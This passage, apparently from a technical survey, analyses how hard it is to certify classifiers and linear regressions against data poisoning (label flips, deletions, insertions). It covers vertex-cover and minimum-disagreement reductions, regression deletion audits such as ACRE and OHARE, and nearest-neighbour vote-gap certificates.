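If the training set may not contain duplicates, pairs of opposite points can replace them. The construction adds $p+1$ new features and, for each one, two examples labeled +1. One example has +1 in that feature, the other has −1, and both have zeros elsewhere. The two scores add up to $2b$, where $b$ is the bias, so a classifier with a negative bias gets at least one example in each pair wrong.

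Repeating examples so that misclassifying them adds too many errors is an old technique. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents a proof by Angluin and Laird that also starts from vertex cover. It concerns monotone conjunctions, classifiers that predict "positive" when every feature on some list is 1. Each vertex becomes a positive example with a single 0, and each edge becomes $p+1$ copies of a negative example with two zeros. The best conjunction lists the features of a smallest cover and makes one error for each of them. A linear classifier would fit the same data without errors by counting zeros, much as the biased classifier above counts ones, which shows that a hardness proof for one class of models can fail for a larger class.

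Gupta and colleagues had not revised their preprint by February 2026, and the abstract they published in the AAAI proceedings in March states the theorem unchanged. With the repair, the theorem holds as stated.

The theorem is still about $r$, however. After the two flips in the repaired triangle, the weights 3, 3, −1, 3 with a bias of ½ also fit every label, and they give the test input +1. So whether the attack works on a real model depends on which fitting classifier the learner returns.

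### Approximate answers

A lender might be content to know the minimum, $r$, to within 10%. The repaired reduction makes $r$ equal to the size of the smallest vertex cover, so any fast method that approximates $r$ within some factor also approximates that size within the same factor.

It is easy to find a cover at most twice the size of the smallest one. The algorithm repeatedly picks an edge with neither end in the cover and adds both ends, until every edge has an end in the cover. The factor of two holds because the picked edges share no vertices and any cover must contain at least one end of each. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, give $\sqrt{2} - \varepsilon$ as the best factor that researchers had proved NP-hard without assuming the *Unique Games Conjecture*.

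That conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles that involve assigning labels to the vertices of a graph. Each edge has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some assignment obeys all the rules, finding it is easy, because choosing one vertex's label determines its neighbours' labels, then their neighbours', and so on. The conjecture is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment obeys a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules from those where no assignment obeys more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. Khot and Regev showed in 2008 that if the conjecture is true, approximating vertex cover within any factor below two is NP-hard.

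On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture and a formalisation in the proof-checking language Lean (Xie, 2026, *What the Machine Invented*). Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, note that if the proof is correct, one of their theorems about dividing graphs in two no longer depends on the conjecture. For poisoning, the proof and Khot and Regev's result together imply that approximating $r$ within any factor below two is NP-hard.

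This limits certificates as well as attacks. Unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time method for bounding $r$ from below must sometimes return less than, say, $r/1.9$, which falls short of $r$ by nearly half. Otherwise, the method would approximate vertex cover within a factor of 1.9.

Vertex cover can't yield a stronger result than this, because the edge-picking method approximates it within a factor of two. But an older problem is much closer to $r$ and much harder to approximate.

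### Fitting noisy labels

Theorists often call a linear classifier a *halfspace*, after the region on one side of its boundary. The *minimum-disagreement* problem asks for the halfspace that disagrees with the fewest labels in a data set. If some halfspace fits all the labels, linear programming finds one quickly. If none does, the problem is NP-hard. Johnson and Preparata proved this in 1978 for a geometric version, in which one has points on a sphere and looks for the hemisphere that contains the most of them. (To translate a classification problem without a bias into this form, multiply each input by its label. The classifier is right about an example when the resulting point lies on its positive side.)

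The formula for $r$ is the minimum-disagreement problem with the added condition that the test input gets the label $y_t$. The minimum disagreement is therefore the smaller of the values of $r$ for $y_t = +1$ and $y_t = -1$. This proves, without using graphs, that $r$ is NP-hard to compute.

The proof is slightly unsatisfying, though, because it relies on clean data that no linear classifier fits. On such data, $r$ can be large just because the labels are noisy, even if the test prediction is fragile. A small construction removes this objection by embedding a noisy data set inside a clean one.

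Take any $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and let $M$ be their minimum disagreement. Give each example two more features, a constant 1 and a copy of its own label. As in the earlier repair, add $n+1$ copies of the all-zero input with the label +1. The test input has a 1 in the copied-label feature and zeros elsewhere, and the attacker wants the classifier to label it −1.

The clean data are now trivial to fit. A classifier can read off the copied label, with a weight of 1 on that feature, a bias of ½ and zeros elsewhere, and it then gives the test input +1. To get −1 instead, the attacker needs $u + b < 0$, where $u$ is the weight on the copied label. The all-zero inputs rule out a negative bias, so $u$ must be negative, and the copied label now pulls every prediction in the wrong direction. The original features have to outweigh it. If a positive example keeps its label, for instance, then

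$$w \cdot x_i + c + u + b \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad w \cdot x_i + (c + b) \ge -u > 0,$$

where $c$ is the weight on the constant feature. Negative examples work the same way. The halfspace with weights $w$ and bias $c+b$ is therefore right about every original example whose label the attacker left alone, and the attacker must have flipped at least $M$ labels.

$M$ flips are also enough. We take a halfspace with $M$ disagreements, shift it slightly so that no example lies on the boundary, and scale it up until every score has absolute value at least 1. We then set $u = -\tfrac12$ and $b = \tfrac14$. These terms change no training score by more than ¾, so every original example keeps its prediction, and the test input scores −¼. So $r = M$ on clean data that a linear classifier fits perfectly. Every result on how hard the minimum disagreement is to approximate therefore also applies to $r$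 on such data.

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum disagreement within any constant factor. Amaldi and Kann, and separately Arora and colleagues, showed this in the 1990s, and *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) uses the result in this form. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) reports that approximation is hard even within a factor of $2^{\log^{1-\varepsilon} d}$ for $d$ features, which grows faster than any power of $\log d$ but more slowly than any power of $d$. The best ratio it reports for a polynomial-time algorithm is of order $d/\log d$, which is a weak guarantee for a thousand features.

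Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard to distinguish data sets on which some halfspace agrees with nearly all the labels from data sets on which no halfspace agrees with much more than half. Always predicting the more common label already agrees with at least half. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) strengthened this result by showing that even when an AND of some features agrees with 99% of the labels, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with 51%.

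Suppose an auditor knows that either flipping 1% of the original labels is enough for an attack or the attacker must flip about 49%. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can always determine which is true. This result is much stronger than the factor of two from vertex cover, and it does not depend on the Unique Games Conjecture.

*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) stresses that these NP-hardness results apply only to algorithms that must return a halfspace, so a learner may do better by returning another kind of classifier. This doesn't help a certifier compute $r$, because $r$ is by definition a minimum over halfspaces, and a good classifier of another kind doesn't determine it.

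Ordinary training methods such as logistic regression and support vector machines avoid this problem by minimising a convex loss, which is fast, instead of the number of disagreements. Finding the minimum attack size for these methods is then a bilevel problem of the kind described in the previous section. It needs a separate analysis, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues provide for trained kernel models.

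### Few features, few flips

All these hardness results require the number of features to grow with the data. For a fixed number of features, $r$ is computable in polynomial time, as Johnson and Preparata showed for their hemisphere problem.

With one feature, a linear classifier is a cut on a line with a choice of which side is positive, so there are only about $2n$ cases to try. With two features, the boundary is a line in the plane. There are infinitely many lines, but most of them split the data in the same way. Any line that separates the points into two groups can slide and turn until it touches two of them, without any point crossing over on the way. So it is enough to go through every pair of points, including the test input, and draw the line through them. For each line, the algorithm tries both choices of the positive side and every way of nudging the two touching points to one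 side or the other. It discards the cases in which the test input doesn't get $y_t$, counts the disagreements in the rest, and keeps the smallest count. (If three or more points lie on one line, it has to treat them as a smaller problem with one feature.)

With $d$ features, the boundary passes through $d$ points instead of two, so there are about $n^d$ boundaries and the total time is about $n^{d+1}$. Sorting the points by angle makes each count a small update of the last one, which reduces the time to roughly $n^d \log n$.

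The number of different ways in which a linear classifier can label $n$ points is at most

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For 1,000 points and two features, linear classifiers can produce at most 999,002 of the $2^{1000}$ possible labellings. For ten features the limit is about $5 \times 10^{23}$, which is far too many to enumerate. The smallest data set in Gupta and colleagues' experiments has 1,335 training examples and 16 features, which allows up to about $10^{37}$ labellings.

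There is a better method if the attacker flips only a few labels. Each training label, together with the attacker's label for $x_t$, imposes one condition on the $d+1$ unknown numbers in $w$ and $b$. If no classifier satisfies all the conditions, then by Helly's theorem on convex sets, there is a group of at most $d+2$ conditions that cannot all hold. Linear programming finds such a group. At least one training label in the group has to change, so the algorithm tries dropping each example's condition in turn and solves the linear program again. Checking whether $k$ flips are enough takes at most $(d+2)^k$ linear programs in the last round, however many training examples there are.

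On Gupta and colleagues' handwritten-digit dataset, which has 1,404 training examples and 16 features, this approach needs at most 19 linear programs to prove that no single flip works. Checking two flips takes at most another 324, while trying every pair of labels would take 984,906. For ten flips, though, the last round alone could need $18^{10}$ linear programs, or about 3.6 trillion.

At the other extreme, having very many features makes the problem trivial. If there are at least as many features as training examples, and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), a linear classifier can fit any labels, including the attacker's label for the test input. Then $r$ is zero, and no certificate that relies only on the model being linear can guarantee anything.

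Many practical data sets lie between the two extremes. Gupta and colleagues' text data sets, for example, have 300 or 768 features and between about 7,000 and 18,000 training examples. They have too many features for the boundaries to be enumerated, but not enough to make $r$ trivially zero, so their tool RobustRange computes upper and lower bounds on $r$ instead of its exact value.

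## Deleting examples from a linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights, called coefficients, that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data. Economists often care about the sign of one coefficient, such as the effect of access to loans on a household's profits, and that sign can depend on very few observations. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, examined a microcredit trial in Mexico with 16,560 observations and confirmed that deleting one particular observation reverses the sign of the estimated effect.

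The attacker in this section may only delete observations. The minimum attack size is the smallest number of deletions that makes the refitted coefficient zero or flips its sign. The same methods apply to predictions. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) point out in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* that one can track any weighted sum of the coefficients, and that a prediction is such a sum, with the test input's features as the weights.

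### Changed responses add up

Let $X$ be the matrix with one row of features $x_i^\top$ per observation, and $y$ the list of responses. The least-squares coefficients are $\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, so the prediction for a test input $x$ is

$$x^\top\hat\beta = z \cdot y, \qquad z = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top.$$

The list $z$ depends only on features, so raising the response $y_i$ by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $z_i\delta$, regardless of any changes to the other responses. An attacker who may only change responses therefore faces one of the easy additive problems.

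*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) turned this into an exact certificate. The attacker may change up to $k$ responses, each within its own interval. For example, an auditor who suspects a pay gap could allow every woman's recorded salary to rise by up to $2,000 and leave the men's fixed. The algorithm calculates how far each permitted change could raise the prediction, adds up the $k$ largest rises, and does the same for falls. If the responses are 3 and 4 and their weights are $z = (-1, 2)$, the prediction is 5. Changing one response by at most 1 can produce any prediction from 3 to 7, and no others. Making the changes one at a time, largest effect first, gives the minimum attack size.

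The method is also exact for label flips when least squares is used as a classifier, with 0/1 labels and a threshold. This doesn't conflict with the NP-completeness result for linear classifiers, where an attack succeeds if *any* linear classifier fits the poisoned labels.

### Deletions interact

Deleting an observation removes a row of $X$ as well as a response, so the matrix $X^\top X$ changes too. If $r_i$ is the error of the original fit on observation $i$, deleting a set $D$ changes the coefficients by

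$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-D} = \Big(\sum_{i \notin D} x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i \in D} r_i x_i.$$

The second sum is additive, but the inverse matrix in front of it depends on how much variation is left in the features, so each deletion can magnify the effect of the others.

Six points are enough to show this. A and B both lie at $(3, 3)$, C and D at $(1, 5)$, and E and F at $(1, -6)$. The model is a line through the origin with slope $\sum x_iy_i / \sum x_i^2$.

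| Deleted points | Slope of the refitted line |
|---|---|
| None | 16/22 = 0.73 |
| A (or B) | 7/13 = 0.54 |
| C (or D) | 11/21 = 0.52 |
| C and D | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| A and C | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| A and B | −2/4 = −0.50 |

C and D are individually the most influential points, but deleting both leaves the slope positive. A and B are the only pair whose deletion reverses its sign. The slope stays positive as long as one of them remains. Deleting both leaves only 4 of the original 22 units of $\sum x_i^2$, which multiplies their combined effect by 5.5. A greedy search, which always deletes the point with the largest current effect, removes C, then A, then B, so it needs three deletions instead of two.

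Sorting the points by $x_i(y_i - \theta x_i)$ works better. The slope is at most $\theta$ exactly when these terms sum to at most zero over the remaining points, and deleting a point removes only its own term from the sum. For $\theta = 0$, the six terms are 9, 9, 5, 5, −6 and −6, which total 16. Deleting the two nines makes the total negative, and no single deletion does. With one feature and no intercept, sorting therefore gives the exact minimum attack size.

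*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) uses repeated selections of this kind to find how far $k$ deletions can move the slope. The algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible change and gives each point the score $x_ir_i + \eta x_i^2$. It deletes the $k$ points with the highest scores, uses the actual change in slope as the next guess, and stops when it selects the same set twice. For two deletions from the six points, the algorithm starts with a guess of zero and selects C and D, which changes the slope by 0.43. With 0.43 as the new guess, A and B score 6.3 each, while C and D score only 4.7. Deleting A and B changes the slope by 1.23, and the next round selects them again, so the algorithm stops. On a million observations with 100,000 deletions, it takes less than 0.2 seconds.

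When the regression has other features, Konrad and Kuschnig subtract what those features explain only once, before deleting any examples. An ordinary refit would estimate that part again after each deletion, even if it is only an intercept, so their optimum may not be the optimum for the full regression.

Freund and Hopkins give an exact algorithm for regression with an intercept and a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a household was offered a loan. The coefficient is then the difference between two group averages. For any division of the deletions between the groups, deleting the highest responses in the treated group and the lowest in the other lowers a positive coefficient the most. The algorithm takes $O(n\log n)$ time. On seven microcredit trials, it found minimum attack sizes between 1 and 15 in less than a second altogether.

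### More features, larger exponents

With several features, the attacker must also account for the other coefficients, which shift with every deletion. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, study how the difficulty grows with the number of features. Given $n$ observations with $d$ features and a number $k$, the problem is to decide whether the minimum attack size is at most $k$. Their Theorem 1.3 states that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can do this in time $n^{o(d)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $d$, as in $n^{\sqrt d}$. They let the attacker delete part of an observation by giving it a weight between 0 and 1, but their proof also works for whole deletions.

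In the same notation, the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with $N$ variables in time $2^{o(N)}$. To connect it to regression, Moitra and Rohatgi use the problem of satisfying as many equations as possible from a list of linear equations in $d$ unknowns. Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote had shown in 2009 that this problem has no $n^{o(d)}$ algorithm if the hypothesis is true. One way to prove it goes through the problem of finding mutual friends:

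1. Take a 3-SAT formula whose number of clauses is proportional to $N$, and split the clauses into $d$ groups. For each group, list every way of setting its variables that satisfies its clauses. Two entries from different groups are compatible if they agree on the variables they share. The formula is satisfiable exactly when one can choose an entry from each group so that all $d$ are compatible with one another.
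2. Number the entries in each group from 1 to at most $m$, and let the unknown $\lambda_g$ stand for the choice in group $g$. For each entry $a$ of group $g$, write the equation $\lambda_g = a$. For each compatible pair, $a$ in group $g$ and $b$ in group $h$, write $\lambda_g + M\lambda_h = a + Mb$, with $M$ larger than $m$.

A solution can satisfy at most one equation for each group and one for each pair of groups, and it reaches that maximum exactly when all its choices are compatible. Each group has at most $2^{O(N/d)}$ entries, so an algorithm that solved the equation problem in time $n^{o(d)}$ would solve 3-SAT in time $2^{o(N)}$.

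Moitra and Rohatgi's own step is to turn each equation $v\cdot\lambda = c$ into an observation with features $(c, v)$ and response $c$. The coefficients $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ fit all these observations perfectly. After the attacker deletes some observations, a fit whose first coefficient is zero can be equally good only if its other coefficients solve every remaining equation. The attacker must therefore leave a solvable system, so the minimum attack size is $n$ minus the largest number of equations that can be solved simultaneously.

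After such an attack, the old coefficients still fit perfectly too, so the data no longer determine the first coefficient. Moitra and Rohatgi count the attack as successful if *some* best fit sets that coefficient to zero. The proof doesn't need this convention, because we can add $n+1$ observations whose first feature is a tiny $\varepsilon$, whose other features are zero and whose response is $-\varepsilon$. If the remaining equations are solvable, the only perfect fits now have a first coefficient of −1, so the attack changes the coefficient's sign. If they aren't, a small enough $\varepsilon$ leaves the coefficient positive.

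OpenAI's October 2026 algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{o(N)}$ steps (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). The hypothesis is therefore false, and the theorem no longer rules out an $n^{o(d)}$ algorithm. The reduction is still valid, though. When it starts from a graph of friendships instead of a formula, it shows that the problem with whole deletions is NP-complete when $d$ is part of the input, and that an algorithm with running time $f(d)$ times a fixed power of $n$ would find $d$ mutual friends equally fast. Froese and Hertrich reported in 2024 that theorists widely believe this to be impossible, and a faster 3-SAT algorithm doesn't by itself make it possible.

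NP-completeness concerns an unlimited number of features and leaves open how the running time grows for a fixed number, such as two or ten. Theorem 1.3 is about how fast the exponent in the running time must rise as features are added.

For a fixed number of features, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if fractional deletions are allowed. Once the other $d-1$ coefficients are fixed, the errors are known and a linear program finds the best weights for the observations. Moitra and Rohatgi's exact algorithm searches over those $d-1$ values in time $n^{O(d^3)}$, which is far too slow to use. Their PartitionAndApprox algorithm divides the space of coefficients into roughly $n^d$ regions in which the errors hardly vary, and solves one linear program for each. It gets within about $12\varepsilon n$ deletions of the true answer, provided that no fit passes extremely close to more than a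 fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. Under a stronger condition of this kind, their NetApprox algorithm tries a finite grid of coefficients and gets within about $3\varepsilon n$. It takes time $(\sqrt d/(\varepsilon\delta^2))^d$ times a power of $n$ that doesn't depend on $d$, where $\delta$ sets how close counts as too close.

Freund and Hopkins ran modified versions of both algorithms that always give valid bounds. On 156 two-feature regressions from a data set of Boston house prices, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other in 116. They reported that the method gave no useful bounds beyond three features.

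### Finding small attacks

Most audits in economics use a faster method that Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed in 2020. It replaces the changing matrix in the deletion formula with the original $X^\top X$. Observation $i$ then has a fixed *influence score*,

$$e^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\, r_i,$$

where $e$ picks out the coefficient of interest. The method sorts the scores and adds up the largest. For the six points above, the positive scores total only 0.61, less than the slope of 0.73, so the approximation predicts that no set of deletions can reverse the sign.

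If the analyst deletes the suggested observations, refits the model and sees the sign change, those deletions are enough to reverse the result, and their number is an upper bound on the minimum. If the sign doesn't change, the analyst can't conclude anything about the minimum. Some researchers have overlooked this. Freund and Hopkins describe a study of incarceration in the American South, with 504 observations and 48 features, that used the influence method and reported that reversing its result would take deleting at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins used an integer-programming solver to find 28 observations, less than 6% of the data, whose deletion reverses the result.

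Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for ordinary data on which such methods fail. In one test, they added a single point at $(10^6, 10^6)$ to a thousand points with a slope of about −1. The outlier pulls the slope to nearly +1. Because the fitted line then passes almost exactly through the outlier, its error and influence score are tiny, so the influence method deletes an ordinary point instead. Computing the exact effect of each single deletion solves this case, but it fails when ten outliers lie close together, since deleting one leaves nine in place. Both methods also failed on real gene-expression data from 65,539 cells. Deleting 172 cells reverses the coefficient's sign, but neither method found a way to reverse it even when allowed to delete 656.

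Greedy search, which recomputes the effects after every deletion, passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. With 75,000 observations and 50 features, it took 75 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for influence scores. Huang and colleagues recommend greedy search, but they considered only attacks on up to 1% of the data. Moitra and Rohatgi tried a larger attack, on a regression of Boston house prices on zoning and crime. Greedy search deleted 90% of the observations to remove the effect of zoning, although deleting 27% was enough. In a microcredit trial in Mongolia, Konrad and Kuschnig found that one early choice led greedy search to worse sets of deletions as the number of deletions grew. It still found the minimum of 15 deletions needed to reverse the sign of the effect in that trial, so how much its mistakes matter depends on the question.

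### Proving that no small attack exists

A certificate needs a lower bound on the minimum attack size. Freund and Hopkins derive one from two numbers computed from the whole data set. The first, $C_2$, limits how concentrated the features are. For every direction $v$, it satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_i (x_i\cdot v)^4 \le C_2 \Big(\frac1n\sum_i (x_i\cdot v)^2\Big)^2.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, deleting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data then removes at most a fraction $\sqrt{C_2\varepsilon}$ of $\sum_i(x_i\cdot v)^2$ in any direction. For Gaussian features $C_2$ is about 3, so deleting 1% of the observations removes at most about 17%. The second number, $C_1$, similarly limits the products of features and errors. Together they show that reversing a coefficient $\hat\beta_1$ requires deleting at least a fraction

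$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\hat\beta_1^2}{\big(a\sqrt{C_1} + |\hat\beta_1|\sqrt{C_2}\big)^2}$$

of the data, where $a$ is the square root of the first diagonal entry of $(\frac1n X^\top X)^{-1}$. The method is called spectral because it computes $C_1$ and $C_2$ from the largest singular values of two matrices.

On 1,000 artificial observations with four Gaussian features, the spectral method proved that an attack needs at least 102 deletions, while the best known attack used 409. No other method that Freund and Hopkins tried gave any lower bound on this data. The spectral method did badly on real data. For a microcredit trial in Bosnia, it proved that an attack needs at least 3 deletions, when the true minimum is 13, and it gave no lower bound for the larger econometric regressions.

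Rubinstein and Hopkins get better results by treating the additive part of the problem exactly. They rescale the features so that $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix and write $M_D = \sum_{i\in D}x_ix_i^\top$ for the deleted part. The deletion formula becomes

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-D} = \sum_{i\in D} r_ix_i + (I - M_D)^{-1}M_D\sum_{i\in D} r_ix_i.$$

The first term is the sum of influence scores, so sorting the scores is enough to maximise it. The second term contains all the interactions. It is usually small when few observations are deleted, so a crude upper bound is good enough. The ACRE algorithm bounds the second term by a product of three factors, each of which depends on how long the sum of $k$ vectors from a given list can be. Finding that maximum length exactly is hard, so ACRE bounds it too. The squared length of such a sum is a total of $k^2$ inner products, so ACRE adds up the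 $k$ largest inner products for each vector and then adds up the $k$ largest of these totals. The resulting bounds are valid for any data set and take $O(n^2d + n^2\log n)$ time to compute.

ACRE's bound becomes infinite when a feature records a category, such as a country, because deleting every observation from one country makes the matrix $I - M_D$ singular. A second algorithm, OHARE, first subtracts the category averages, then uses dynamic programming to divide the deletions among the categories. Rubinstein and Hopkins ran it on 14 regressions from three published studies. The table gives some of the results, with upper bounds from greedy search.

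| Regression | Observations | Features | Smallest attack found | Proved minimum | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy and reported GDP growth | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 | 25 s |
| Cash transfers, tightest of six | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 6 s |
| Cash transfers, loosest of six | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 | 29 s |
| Oregon health insurance, loosest of seven | 21,601 | 18 | 118 | 31 | 7 min 20 s |

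In one case the lower and upper bounds are equal, so the minimum attack size is exactly five. In the others, the upper bound is up to about four times the lower bound. The main practical limit is memory, because the method stores three $n \times n$ matrices. One of the Oregon regressions needed more than 51 gigabytes.

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, prove that if observations are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and the features are not nearly redundant, with high probability deleting a small fraction of the observations won't change the coefficients much, whichever ones are deleted. The fragile economic data sets violate these conditions. In the cash-transfer data, many of the influential households have responses 5 or 10 standard deviations above the mean, and in the GDP data the influential observations come from a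 few countries and years. Replacing squared error with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight, raised the number of deletions needed to reverse the cash-transfer results by a factor of roughly two to six. However, those numbers come from searches for attacks, so they don't certify the Huber fit.

### Deletions that flip a classification

Classifiers have no closed formula for the refitted model, but influence scores can still approximate it. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used these scores to search for small sets of training texts whose deletion flips a logistic regression's prediction. In one case, the model had wrongly labelled a favourable film review as negative, and deleting a single hostile training review that also mentioned sex and drugs flipped the prediction.

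Their first algorithm adds up influence scores until the predicted probability should cross the threshold. The second updates the model as if that set had been removed, recomputes the scores, and looks for a smaller set inside the first. For hate-speech detection from word counts, the second algorithm reduced the average set from 808 texts to 415, so the first algorithm's sets were often far from minimal. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) applies similar approximations to the logistic regressions that rank language models by people's votes.

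None of these searches gives a certificate. For tweets represented by a neural language model, Yang and colleagues' second algorithm proposed a set for 90% of test inputs, but retraining flipped the prediction for only 68%. For student essays, it found a set in only about one case in ten, but that doesn't show that the other predictions are safe.

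## Nearest neighbours and naive Bayes: easy cases and their hard variants

A *k-nearest-neighbour* classifier stores the training set and predicts the most common label among the $k$ examples closest to the test input. Unlike linear regression, it has no coefficients to refit when the training data change. A changed training example can only affect which examples vote and how, so counting votes is enough for a certificate. Naive Bayes is almost as simple, since it only counts how often each feature value occurs with each label. Yet small changes to the certification problem make it NP-hard or coNP-hard for these models too.

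### Counting the neighbours' votes

Suppose label $a$ gets $s_a$ of the $k$ votes and the runner-up $b$ gets $s_b$. A single flip, deletion, insertion or replacement changes at most one of the $k$ votes. At worst, a vote for $a$ becomes a vote for $b$, which narrows the lead by two. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, therefore certify the prediction against

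$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + t}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if $a$ wins a tie against $b$ and 0 otherwise. Examples at equal distances need a fixed order too, which the attacker can't influence.

The same formula applies to an ensemble's votes, where it rests on the unit-cost assumption. For nearest neighbours that assumption is true, because each voter is one training example and an attacker who changes its label controls its vote. The certificate is therefore exact for label flips and arbitrary replacements. For insertions and deletions it is sound but can be too cautious.

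Suppose $k = 5$ and the ten nearest examples, in order of distance, have labels A, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, B, B. The vote among the first five is 4–1 for A, so the certified radius is one.

- **Flips.** Two flips turn 4–1 into 2–3, so the minimum attack size is two.
- **Insertions.** A new B next to the test input pushes out the fifth neighbour, an A, and the count becomes 3–2. The next one pushes out the fourth neighbour, which is a B, and gains nothing. The attacker needs three.
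- **Deletions.** Each deleted neighbour lets in the next example in line. B needs three votes and its third example is ninth in line, so the attacker must delete four of the six As ahead of it.

Fan and Koutris (2022), in *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, give an exact test for deletions that takes little longer than sorting the examples by distance. For each rival label, the algorithm goes through the examples from near to far and keeps the $k$ that suit the attacker best. To make room for each new example, it drops one with the predicted label if it can, otherwise one with a third label, and one with the rival label only if there is no other choice. The attack succeeds if the rival label can get as many votes as the predicted label within the deletion budget.

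All of this treats $k$ as fixed. Many owners choose $k$ by cross-validation, trying many values and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on held-out parts of the training set. A poisoned example far from the test input can then change $k$ from 3 to 5 and flip the prediction without being a neighbour. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that the vote-gap certificate is unsound for this larger procedure. Their method starts with a check that is quick and sound. If that fails, it narrows down which deletions could matter and recomputes $k$ and the prediction for those. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it settled every test input for up to 150 deletions, while the vote gap settled 10%. This somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage, because its total includes predictions that it proved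 breakable, which a vote gap can't prove.

The features used to measure distance must also be protected from poisoning. Jia and colleagues measured distances with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. This raised by 43 percentage points the share of CIFAR10 inputs that were both classified correctly and certified against 500 poisoned examples, but the guarantee assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP.

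### Several test inputs at once

A *radius-nearest-neighbour* classifier counts the votes of all training examples within a fixed distance $r$ of the test input, so inserting or deleting one example doesn't change which others vote. Jia and colleagues use this property to derive a collective certificate for groups of test inputs with different predicted labels.

Suppose three such inputs have leads of 5, 6 and 7 votes, ties go to the attacker, and the budget is four replacements, each of which deletes one example and inserts another. In the worst case, all four inserted examples vote for the rival label at all three inputs, which reduces the leads to 1, 2 and 3. A deleted example has only one label, so deleting it can take a vote from the predicted label at only one of the three inputs. Overturning all three predictions would therefore take $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ deletions, and the attacker has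 four. At least one prediction survives, even though the pointwise radii of 2, 2 and 3 are all below the budget.

For a whole test set, one divides the inputs into groups of this kind and adds up their guarantees. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this raised the certified share by 15.1 percentage points at 1,000 poisoned examples. The argument fails for $k$ nearest neighbours because an inserted example pushes out an old neighbour, so a single insertion can take votes away from the predicted labels of several inputs.

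The bound is fast to compute but not exact, and an exact collective certificate is NP-hard even for two classes and label flips. Vertex cover gives a short proof. Each vertex of the graph becomes a training example labelled +1. Each edge becomes a test input whose only voters are its two end vertices and one −1 example of its own. (To arrange this, put each vertex at distance 1 along its own axis and each test input halfway between its two vertices. Shift its −1 example from there by ½ along another new axis, and set $r = 0.75$.)

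Every test input now has a 2–1 vote for +1, and flipping the label of either end vertex overturns it. So $k$ flips can overturn all the predictions at once exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size $k$. For a triangle, one flip can overturn any single prediction, but overturning all three takes two. Each pointwise radius can still be found by counting votes, and the difficulty comes entirely from flips that affect several test inputs at once.

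### Training sets with gaps

Real training sets often have missing entries. Database researchers call the complete versions of such a set, one for each way of filling the gaps, its *possible worlds*. They had long studied the "certain answers" to a query, which are correct in every possible world. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to machine learning in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*. A prediction is certain if the learner gives the same label whichever world it trains on.

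This is the definition of a certificate from the first section, with possible worlds in place of the training sets an attacker can produce. With missing values, the locations are fixed and only their contents are unknown, whereas a poisoning budget also lets the attacker choose which data to change. There are still too many worlds to try, since a hundred incomplete rows with ten candidate versions each give $10^{100}$.

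For nearest neighbours with two labels, checking two possible worlds is enough to certify a prediction. To test whether label B is possible, Karlaš and colleagues put every B example at its closest candidate position and every A example at its farthest. Moving a B example closer or an A example farther away never reduces B's votes, so if B loses in this world, it loses in all of them. They then do the same for A. Fan and Koutris note that the candidates can form a continuous range, because only the nearest and farthest positions matter.

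Karlaš and colleagues count in polynomial time how many worlds give each label. Suppose $k = 1$ and there are three training examples with two candidate versions each, which makes eight worlds. The candidates, from farthest to nearest, are 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a, 1b, 3b. Example 3 has label 0 and the others have label 1.

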